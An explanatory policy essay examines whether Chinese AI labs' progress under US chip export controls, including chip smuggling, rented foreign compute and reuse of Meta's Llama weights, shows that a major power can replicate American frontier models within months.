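# Chinese AI Labs Under US Export Controls: What Their Progress Shows About a Major Power's Ability to Match American Models

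## The argument and its basic terms

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Over roughly the same period, the leading American developers have kept their best models on their own servers, where customers can use them but cannot copy them. Chinese developers have nonetheless built models that trail the American ones by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap between 2023 and the end of 2025 at about seven months. Some people conclude from this record that if a country like China can build an equivalent model within months, American developers gain little security against it by keeping their models to themselves. Whether the record supports that conclusion depends on what the Chinese developers had to work with and how much a lead of a few months matters.

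Four Chinese companies supply most of the evidence. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models and was planning a Hong Kong stock listing in July 2026, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Gul lists many other companies with their own model families, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players in this wider field.

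### Weights, and what it means to have them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. After training, what the model has learned is stored in the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights and a few other learned values), according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the independent commentator scaling01 (2026). The weights are data in a file, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, while anyone without it has to train another.

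Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an immense quantity of general text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for a particular task. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Some of this stage consists of giving the model more examples to imitate, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward doesn't require a human judge. Bengio and colleagues report that post-training requires only moderate computing power but a lot of labor, and that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage.

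The division between pretraining and post-training matters for the Chinese cases because a developer can get outside help with one stage but not the other. A company that downloads somebody else's base model skips pretraining, which needs the most chips, while one that collects another model's answers gets help mainly with post-training.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Accounts of training costs more often use the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour, because chips have an hourly rental price.

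A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Most developers of closed models sell access through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose, because most of their developers keep the training data and code private. Others can't repeat the training from the weights alone.

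Suppose a foreign military wants to use an American model. If it has API access, it sends its requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can look for signs of misuse and restrict or block its access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) treats this power to restrict access as the main thing a developer gives up by releasing weights. If the military has the weights, it can run the model offline on its own machines, unobserved by the developer, train away the model's refusals, and keep the model permanently. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can withdraw them afterward. (Several of the contributors work at Z.ai, which releases open-weight models.) They also note that running or modifying the largest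 models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This is much less of an obstacle for a major power than for a criminal gang.

API access can still help others reproduce some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it requires an existing teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models.

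American law plays a small part in keeping weights private. In January 2025 BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, citing national security and foreign policy. It covers models trained with 10^26 operations or more, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), that count includes fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data. The rule is still in the regulations, but according to another law firm, Pillsbury, the government has chosen not to enforce it. So the weights stay private mostly because their owners want them to. The owners have security reasons, which are the only ones at issue here, and also commercial ones, since a company that sells subscriptions and API access does not want customers running the model themselves.

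### The argument in steps

The frontier is the highest capability of any model known to the public at a given date. To replicate a frontier model is to train one's own model to equal its capability without having its weights. A replica in this sense is not a copy. Its weights differ, its design may differ, and it may equal the original at programming while falling short in mathematics, so a claim of replication always needs the question "at what?" With those terms, the argument runs:

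1. A major power can replicate a frontier model within months of its appearance.
2. So withholding the model's weights denies that power little.
3. So the security case for withholding weights is weak as regards that power.

The security case is roughly the one that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes for staying ahead of China in general. *2028* argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to serve mass repression and shift the balance of power among nations, so it matters who has the best AI. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, considers computing power the most important ingredient of the lead.

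The first statement is a factual claim, and the Chinese cases are direct evidence about it. Inferring the second from it requires two further assumptions. One is that a few months matter little, which could be true in a slow-moving field but not in a fast one. The other is that a replica is as good as the weights themselves, which is doubtful for at least two reasons. A power that received the weights would save the chips and money needed for replication and could use them for the next model. It would also have the same system that American companies and agencies rely on. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, and an attacker with the actual weights would presumably do better.

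The last step holds only because it is limited by the phrase "as regards that power". A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model in months or years, and publishing weights gives them to everyone at once. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about China and still oppose release. A mistaken release is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds weights needlessly can still publish them next year.

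Other arguments reach similar conclusions without relying on replication, so they could be right even if replication took ten years. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to closing models partly because foreign spies could steal the weights anyway. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, pointed out that risks would persist if other capable countries released weights of their own.

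### Lag and forward-looking lag

The lag is the time between the first American model at a given level of capability and the first Chinese model at that level. If an American company reached a level in January and a Chinese company reached it in August, the lag was seven months. The dates are those on which the public learned of the models. Developers often use a model internally before then (scaling01 cites an Anthropic model that staff had six weeks before its announcement), so the lag between public dates can differ from the lag between the laboratories.

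One can measure a lag only at levels that Chinese models have already reached. The argument's first premise concerns today's American frontier, which they have not reached yet. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will still need to reach it. As scaling01 points out, estimating this lag requires a forecast, which depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up the work.

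The lag and the forward-looking lag can differ. Suppose that, on an invented scale, American models gain 12 points a year, Chinese models gain 8, and the gap today is 6 points. American models were at today's Chinese level six months ago, so the lag is six months. Chinese models will need nine months to reach today's American level, so the forward-looking lag is nine months. With steady progress, the lag is the gap divided by the American rate and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the Chinese rate, so the two are equal only if both sides improve equally fast. A short measured lag is therefore good evidence for the first premise as long as Chinese models improve as fast as American ones, and weaker evidence if they improve more slowly.

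Chinese labs' progress bears on the argument because the labs had no legitimate access to the weights of the American models they were trying to match. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that these models stayed closed. The Chinese labs made their progress by training their own models or building on weaker ones, which is the situation the argument describes.

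Some American weights were available in the meantime, including those of Meta's Llama models. Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that Meta also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. This is a real qualification, but a limited one: Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it is their best weights that have stayed private. (Nor is everything on the Chinese side open. Nearly all the leading models are, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.)

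### Several causes at once

Withheld weights were only one of the conditions under which Chinese developers worked. They also faced the chip controls, but they could read published research, download the American weights that were released, and get answers from American models over the internet. The lag resulted from all these conditions together, not from withheld weights alone.

Some lag would appear even with no controls and no secrets, because one side spends more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains the mechanism. Better methods steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. The biggest spender reaches the capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, once the requirement has fallen far enough. By then, the same improvements have given the biggest spender more advanced capabilities. As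 a hypothetical example, suppose the requirement halves every six months, both budgets stay fixed, and the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power. The follower must wait for two halvings, so it reaches the capability a year after the leader.

Each condition either lengthens or shortens the lag. Chip controls lengthen it by reducing the follower's computing power, though by less than intended if Chinese companies obtain smuggled chips, as US officials allege. Published research shortens it because the follower gets better methods without paying to discover them. Downloadable weights shorten it by supplying a base model that somebody else paid for. Access to the outputs of American models shortens it through distillation. scaling01 also suggests that catching up is easier than leading because the follower can see from the frontier which direction to go.

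How much each of these contributed is disputed. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September 2026 that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, and that analysts said this was not the only explanation for their progress. Beijing calls such accusations baseless, according to DW. In his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire credits the chip controls with helping to create the American lead, and thinks that closing the loopholes in access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools could extend it to years. The gap of a few months can therefore be evidence both that withholding weights achieves little and that withholding chips achieves a good deal. If both are right, a major power with unrestricted chips would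 replicate American models faster than China has, and the first premise would be stronger than the Chinese record suggests. But a power cut off from American outputs and research might take much longer, which would weaken the premise.

The observed lag already includes the effects of every cause, so we can judge China's ability to match American models under present conditions without separating them. Separating them matters once a condition changes, for instance if American companies manage to stop distillation, or once someone applies the Chinese record to a different country. A company that trained its own base model and disclosed the computing power it used is better evidence of independent replication than one that started from Llama. The most useful case for separating the causes would be an American model that its developer kept from general release altogether, since Chinese companies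 would have to match it without its weights and with little or no access to its answers.

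## US chip controls and the computing power Chinese labs obtained

Most AI developers train their models on graphics processors, or GPUs, from Nvidia, an American company whose chips TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The US government can therefore require a license for each sale to China and refuse to grant one. It has changed the terms roughly once a year since October 2022, and twice Nvidia responded by designing a chip just within the new limits. The chips a Chinese developer could legally buy therefore depended on when it built its model.

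### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a license to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed, which BIS later named total processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 barely met both thresholds. It performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 4,990, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. BIS also restricted chipmaking machinery in the same rule, to keep Chinese factories from producing substitutes.

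The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get its chips below just one. It kept their arithmetic speed the same, slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese companies could buy these legally for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, so a high arithmetic score alone was enough to require a license. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of arithmetic into a small area. These changes ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. For its next chip, the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic speed instead of link speed, to about 15% of the H100's, and kept the links and memory fast. The H20 scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the rule began. The 2023 rule also covered sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies,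 so the obvious way for those companies to use the best chips abroad was to rent space in someone else's data center.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2.0 | Until October 2023 |
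| H100 | 990 | 900 | 3.4 | None since October 2022 |
| H800 | 990 | 400 | 3.4 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Until April 2025, then again from mid-2025 |
| H200 | 990 | 900 | 4.8 | By individual license since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 1,800 | 8.0 | None |

### Slower links and slower arithmetic

Bandwidth matters because no single chip can train a frontier model. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second, one H100 would need more than 1,600 years for the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-4. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. Groups of chips process different batches of text and then average their corrections to the weights. Within a group, several chips often share a large multiplication and swap partial results many times for each batch. A chip that has finished its part must wait for results from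 the others, and slower links lengthen that wait.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one training step on H100s takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 40 milliseconds of data exchange. On H800s the arithmetic still takes 100 milliseconds but the exchange takes 90, so the step grows from 140 to 190 milliseconds, or 36% longer. Much of this loss is avoidable. A programmer can arrange for the chip to send one set of numbers while it calculates the next, and if the two overlap perfectly the step takes 100 milliseconds on either chip. (DeepSeek did a lot of this work when it trained its V3 model on H800s.)

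Overlapping arithmetic with data exchange cannot make up for slower arithmetic. On H20s, the same step needs about 670 milliseconds of arithmetic, and perfect overlap saves only the 40 milliseconds of exchange. To train as fast as before, a developer needs nearly seven times as many chips, plus the electricity to run them and the extra coordination of a larger cluster. Good engineers could therefore largely overcome the 2022 rule's handicap with software, but needed more hardware to overcome the 2023 rule's.

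The H20 is much better at inference, which means running a finished model. A model has to read its weights from memory for every word it writes, and when it serves few users at once, it does little arithmetic on each reading. Memory speed then limits how fast it runs, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The same applies to part of reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating answers for software to grade. A Chinese lab with many H20s was therefore poorly equipped for pre-training but reasonably well equipped for reasoning models and for serving customers.

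### The diffusion rule and its control on weights

By 2024 US officials were more worried about chips reaching China through other countries than about which chips it could buy directly. In January 2025, as the Biden administration was ending, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It would have given close allies nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped access for most other countries, and kept China shut out.

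The same rule contained the control on closed weights described earlier, with its threshold of 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt at any size because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing models outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt. An American company would have needed a license to place the weights of its best closed model in a data center outside the United States and allied countries, but it could have published the same weights without one.

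BIS accepted a limited version of the argument about replication when it exempted weaker closed models, since there is little point in guarding a model when a rival can download a better one. But its rule would still have controlled models whose equivalents a rival might train for itself some months later.

The weights control never had much effect. In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half, the situation Pillsbury described. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the export classification for model weights.

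### From the H20 ban to the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20, which in practice stopped sales, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 exports, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

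President Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and better memory. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 performs arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from January 2026 officials reviewed applications individually, and eligible chips passed through the United States on their way to China, incurring a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Sales of the newer Blackwell chips remained prohibited.

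Few H200s have reached the mainland, in large part because of Beijing's import restrictions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came only in August 2026. According to James, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter ending October 25, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

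China's shortage of this one chip is therefore partly self-imposed, which makes it harder to infer the effect of American policy from the computing power Chinese labs have.

### Stockpiles and smuggled chips

Chinese labs started with a useful stock of legally bought chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first rule took effect. Labs could then legally buy A800s and H800s for a year, and after that the H20. Nvidia reported about $17 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Some of that came from gaming and other products, but the legal trade was still large more than two years after the controls began.

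Smuggling also added to Chinese labs' computing power. Nvidia denied for years that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China, but on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment. Huang also discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating. Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

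An admission that contradicts a company's own past assurances is good evidence that smuggling happens, but the scale of smuggling is harder to establish, and estimates vary widely. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. Classification errors can also produce gaps, and Juniewicz claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 80,000 chips.

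Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher figure in *No Red Flags*. They say data from SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm they write for, show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The two estimates do not directly conflict, since Juniewicz covers only one route over two years. The true number matters a lot, though, because 80,000 chips would be enough for a few large training clusters, while a million would be a major part of China's computing power and more than the stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

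### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent chips that never enter China. It can pay a data center in Malaysia, for example, send its data and code over the internet, and download the trained weights. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, opened the December hearing by citing reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

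American rules did not deal with this directly until November 2026. BIS (2026) described its new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is a combined score of 12 million for each data center or group of linked data centers, calculated in the same way as the 2022 limit of 4,800. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s or roughly 330 Blackwell B200s. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so a lab that stayed under the limit could do little more than run experiments.

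The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements contestable. Whatever their legal status, these rentals were available to Chinese developers for nearly the whole period in which they produced the models discussed here.

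### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek V4

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative. The Ascend 910C, which went into wide use in 2025, has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed on paper. Making enough of them has been the greater difficulty, because Huawei depends on Chinese factories that cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has presumably grown since then.

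DeepSeek optimized V4, released in April 2026, for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that doesn't show which chips the company used to train it. Many people still took the model as proof that China no longer needed Nvidia. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described it as a frontier model "running on domestic Huawei chips that weren't supposed to work." Training a model is more demanding than running it. A copy of a finished model needs a modest number of chips, and if one fails, some users wait a little longer. A training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, with fast links and mature software, and a single failure can interrupt the whole run.

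McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion that US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. DeepSeek named its training chips in its paper on V3 but not in its report on V4. A company that had trained a near-frontier model on Huawei chips would have had strong reason to announce it, especially since Beijing reportedly wanted V4 to run on them. The omission is therefore some evidence that DeepSeek used Nvidia hardware, but that hardware could have been smuggled Blackwells, rented ones, or older chips that DeepSeek bought legally. V4 runs on Huawei chips, but its training hardware is unknown, and the allegation about Blackwells is plausible but not publicly established. V4 is consequently poor evidence that a power without access to American chips could match American models.

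### Shares of the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% measured by performance, or 18% measured by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the Taiwanese news report that gives these figures, adds that Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan.

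Other recent estimates are similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States a nine-to-one advantage over China in AI computing power, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap is much smaller in figures from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who credits China with 21% of global computing capacity and the United States with 46%, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. His figures cover computing capacity in general, so they are a weaker guide to who can train AI models.

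The 10% figure probably understates what Chinese labs could use. Taiwanese customs records show where a chip first went, so a smuggled chip may count toward Malaysia's total, and a chip that Huawei packages in China may not appear unless Epoch AI corrects for it. National counts also credit chips that Chinese labs rent abroad to the countries where the chips are located. I put little weight on the difference between seven to one and nine to one, but even a generous allowance for these omissions would leave the United States with several times as much computing power.

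### Whether the controls failed or worked slowly

The argument that the controls failed rests on how quickly Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that when the controls began in 2022, some experts thought they had put the United States at least three years ahead. Chow writes that the lead shrank to months with DeepSeek's R1 and seemingly to weeks with the Moonshot and Alibaba models of July 2026. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.) This is strong evidence against the view that leaky controls would keep China years behind. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, since nobody knows how small the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought as many H100s as they wanted.

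Defenders of the controls answer that chips last for years, so a ban on new ones takes time to work. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. A hypothetical country that held 30% of that stock and then bought nothing would have 9% after a year and less than 3% after two, even if all its chips kept working. China kept buying, smuggling and renting chips, so its share fell more slowly. By this reasoning, a Chinese lab could still build a competitive model in 2024 on the H800s it bought in 2023, but those chips would not be enough to build one in 2027.

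There are signs of a real shortage. McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4's larger version to most customers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that the new rule and the American labs' own restrictions were hitting tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. Supporters of this reading can always say the effect is still to come, so it can be tested only if it includes a date. If the November rule holds and the argument about stocks is right, the lag should widen during 2027.

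The US government may change the rule before its effects are clear. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy between the two.

I think the two sides are partly talking about different quantities. A country needs only a few large clusters to produce a handful of near-frontier models, and China has had those. It needs far more chips to run the models for hundreds of millions of people and to try out many research ideas at once, and the controls seem to have held China back considerably in both. This matters for the argument about replication because China is several months behind with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power, much of it American in origin.

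## Chinese use of Meta's openly released Llama weights

Chinese developers could download the weights of Meta's Llama language models, released between February 2023 and April 2025, but not those of GPT-4 or Claude. At first Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, but copies leaked online within about a week. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Its terms forbade military use and required companies with more than 700 million users to ask for a license. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) points out that Meta had few ways to enforce these terms.

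A developer can benefit from such a release in several ways, which news reports often conflate. It can copy the design (the arrangement of the layers and the code that implements them) and train its own weights, which saves engineering time but no pretraining. It can also reuse the released weights, which gives it the original model's capability at once and saves the cost of pretraining. A company with thousands of idle chips gains little from skipping a small training run, while a university department may have no other way to get a model.

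### Yi-34B and DeepSeek's first models

The best-known dispute about Llama in China was over a copied design. In early November 2023, 01.AI, a start-up founded by the AI scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee, released a 34-billion-parameter model called Yi-34B on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A developer posting there as ehartford wrote that Yi used exactly Llama's architecture, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model). Hartford wanted the usual names back so that software written for Llama would also run Yi. 01.AI's open-source director, Richard Lin, agreed and apologized, explaining that staff had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

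By then the company was valued at $1 billion, according to TechNode (2023), and many people in China saw the renaming as an attempt to hide the model's origin. Hartford disagreed, saying in South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* that sharing code and architectures is normal among open-source developers, and noting that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data.

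In February 2024, the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training it with new data, which would mean 01.AI had reused Llama's weights. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. It also traced the parts of Llama's design to ideas that others had published before Meta combined them. Google researchers had introduced the activation function and the memory-saving form of attention, and a group at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had introduced the method for tracking word positions. Meta had not released its training data or the code for training from scratch, which EleutherAI considers harder to reproduce.

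The technical details support EleutherAI. 01.AI's paper, *Yi* (2024), says that the code is based on Llama's implementation but that the model was pretrained from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Chinese text. Yi's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama 2's, and its layers are 7,168 numbers wide, a width that no Llama model available at the time had, so 01.AI could not have just loaded Llama's weights into it. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training Yi-34B took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly three-quarters of the number used to train the largest Llama 2 model. 01.AI therefore copied Llama's design but did its own pretraining. The resulting model scored close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

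DeepSeek's first general-purpose language model, released at the end of November 2023, followed Llama's design closely, but DeepSeek trained the weights itself. By May 2024 it had moved away from that design. DeepSeek-V2 used a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each word, and a new form of attention that needs less memory.

01.AI and DeepSeek did not need Llama's weights for any of this, because Meta had described the design in a paper. If Meta had published the paper but withheld the weights, the two companies would mainly have lost the convenience of software that others had written and tested for Llama.

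### ChatBIT and other military research

Chinese military researchers have reused Llama's weights. In a 2024 paper, six researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research institute, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence from public sources and answering military questions. They built it by further training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. When Pomfret and Pang first reported this for Reuters in November 2024, Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized.

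There is little evidence about how well ChatBIT works. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces that figure to a claim that Vicuna-13B's developers made about their own model, which is also based on Llama. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A model trained on military dialogues would use more of the expected phrases even if its analysis were no better. Nobody has shown that the army put ChatBIT into service.

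Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because 100,000 records is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the trillions of tokens are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done for Llama, and a small set of examples can be enough to adapt a pretrained model. For example, 01.AI turned Yi into a chat model with fewer than 10,000 dialogues.

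Using Llama saved the researchers an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 in computing. The range reflects disagreement among reports about whether they used the first Llama or Llama 2, which Meta trained on about one and two trillion tokens respectively. The same rule of thumb gives 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^23 operations for that training, and the estimate assumes that an A100 chip performs 150 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The saving may have decided whether six researchers could do the project, but the sum is trivial for the Chinese state. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have done the training in about a day.

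Cheung also found that researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft and defense conglomerate, used Llama 2 to help plan the jamming of enemy radar, which raised the system's reward score by 25–31% in a simulation. Others at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. These are research papers, and a score in the researchers' own simulation is weak evidence of performance against a real radar. Chinese military and police researchers complained that Llama had seen too little Chinese text. By the time most of this work appeared, they could have downloaded Yi or Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese models trained on far more Chinese text. Withholding Llama in 2024 would probably have caused them some inconvenience.

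### DeepSeek's reasoning models in Llama's weights

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had built on its own V3 base model, along with six smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers. It built four of these from Qwen weights and two from Llama weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists R1 itself as built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but only the smaller models were.

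Using Llama weights saved DeepSeek much more than it saved ChatBIT's developers. Meta trained the larger of the two Llama models, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, and that training would cost around $9 million on rented H100s. But DeepSeek gained no new capability, because its own R1 was already the stronger model and was the source of the reasoning ability added to the Llama weights.

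| Model | Llama's design | Llama's weights | Pretraining cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B (2023) | Yes, slightly modified | No | None |
| DeepSeek's first language model (2023) | Yes, slightly modified | No | None |
| ChatBIT (2024) | Yes | Yes | About $300,000–600,000 |
| R1 imitation with 70 billion parameters (2025) | Yes | Yes | About $9 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Kimi K2 (2024–2025) | No | No | None |

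DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the leading Chinese models, each pretrained their own base models. For the largest ones, size alone makes reuse of Llama implausible, since Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and the largest Llama model Meta has released has 405 billion.

### How much of a head start Llama gave

In March 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Premier Li Qiang that most Chinese language models were built on Llama and warned of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency," according to the South China Morning Post. Mendoza (2024) reported this as an explanation for China's lag. Using another developer's base model can help a lab start quickly, but the lab may still be unable to build the next one itself.

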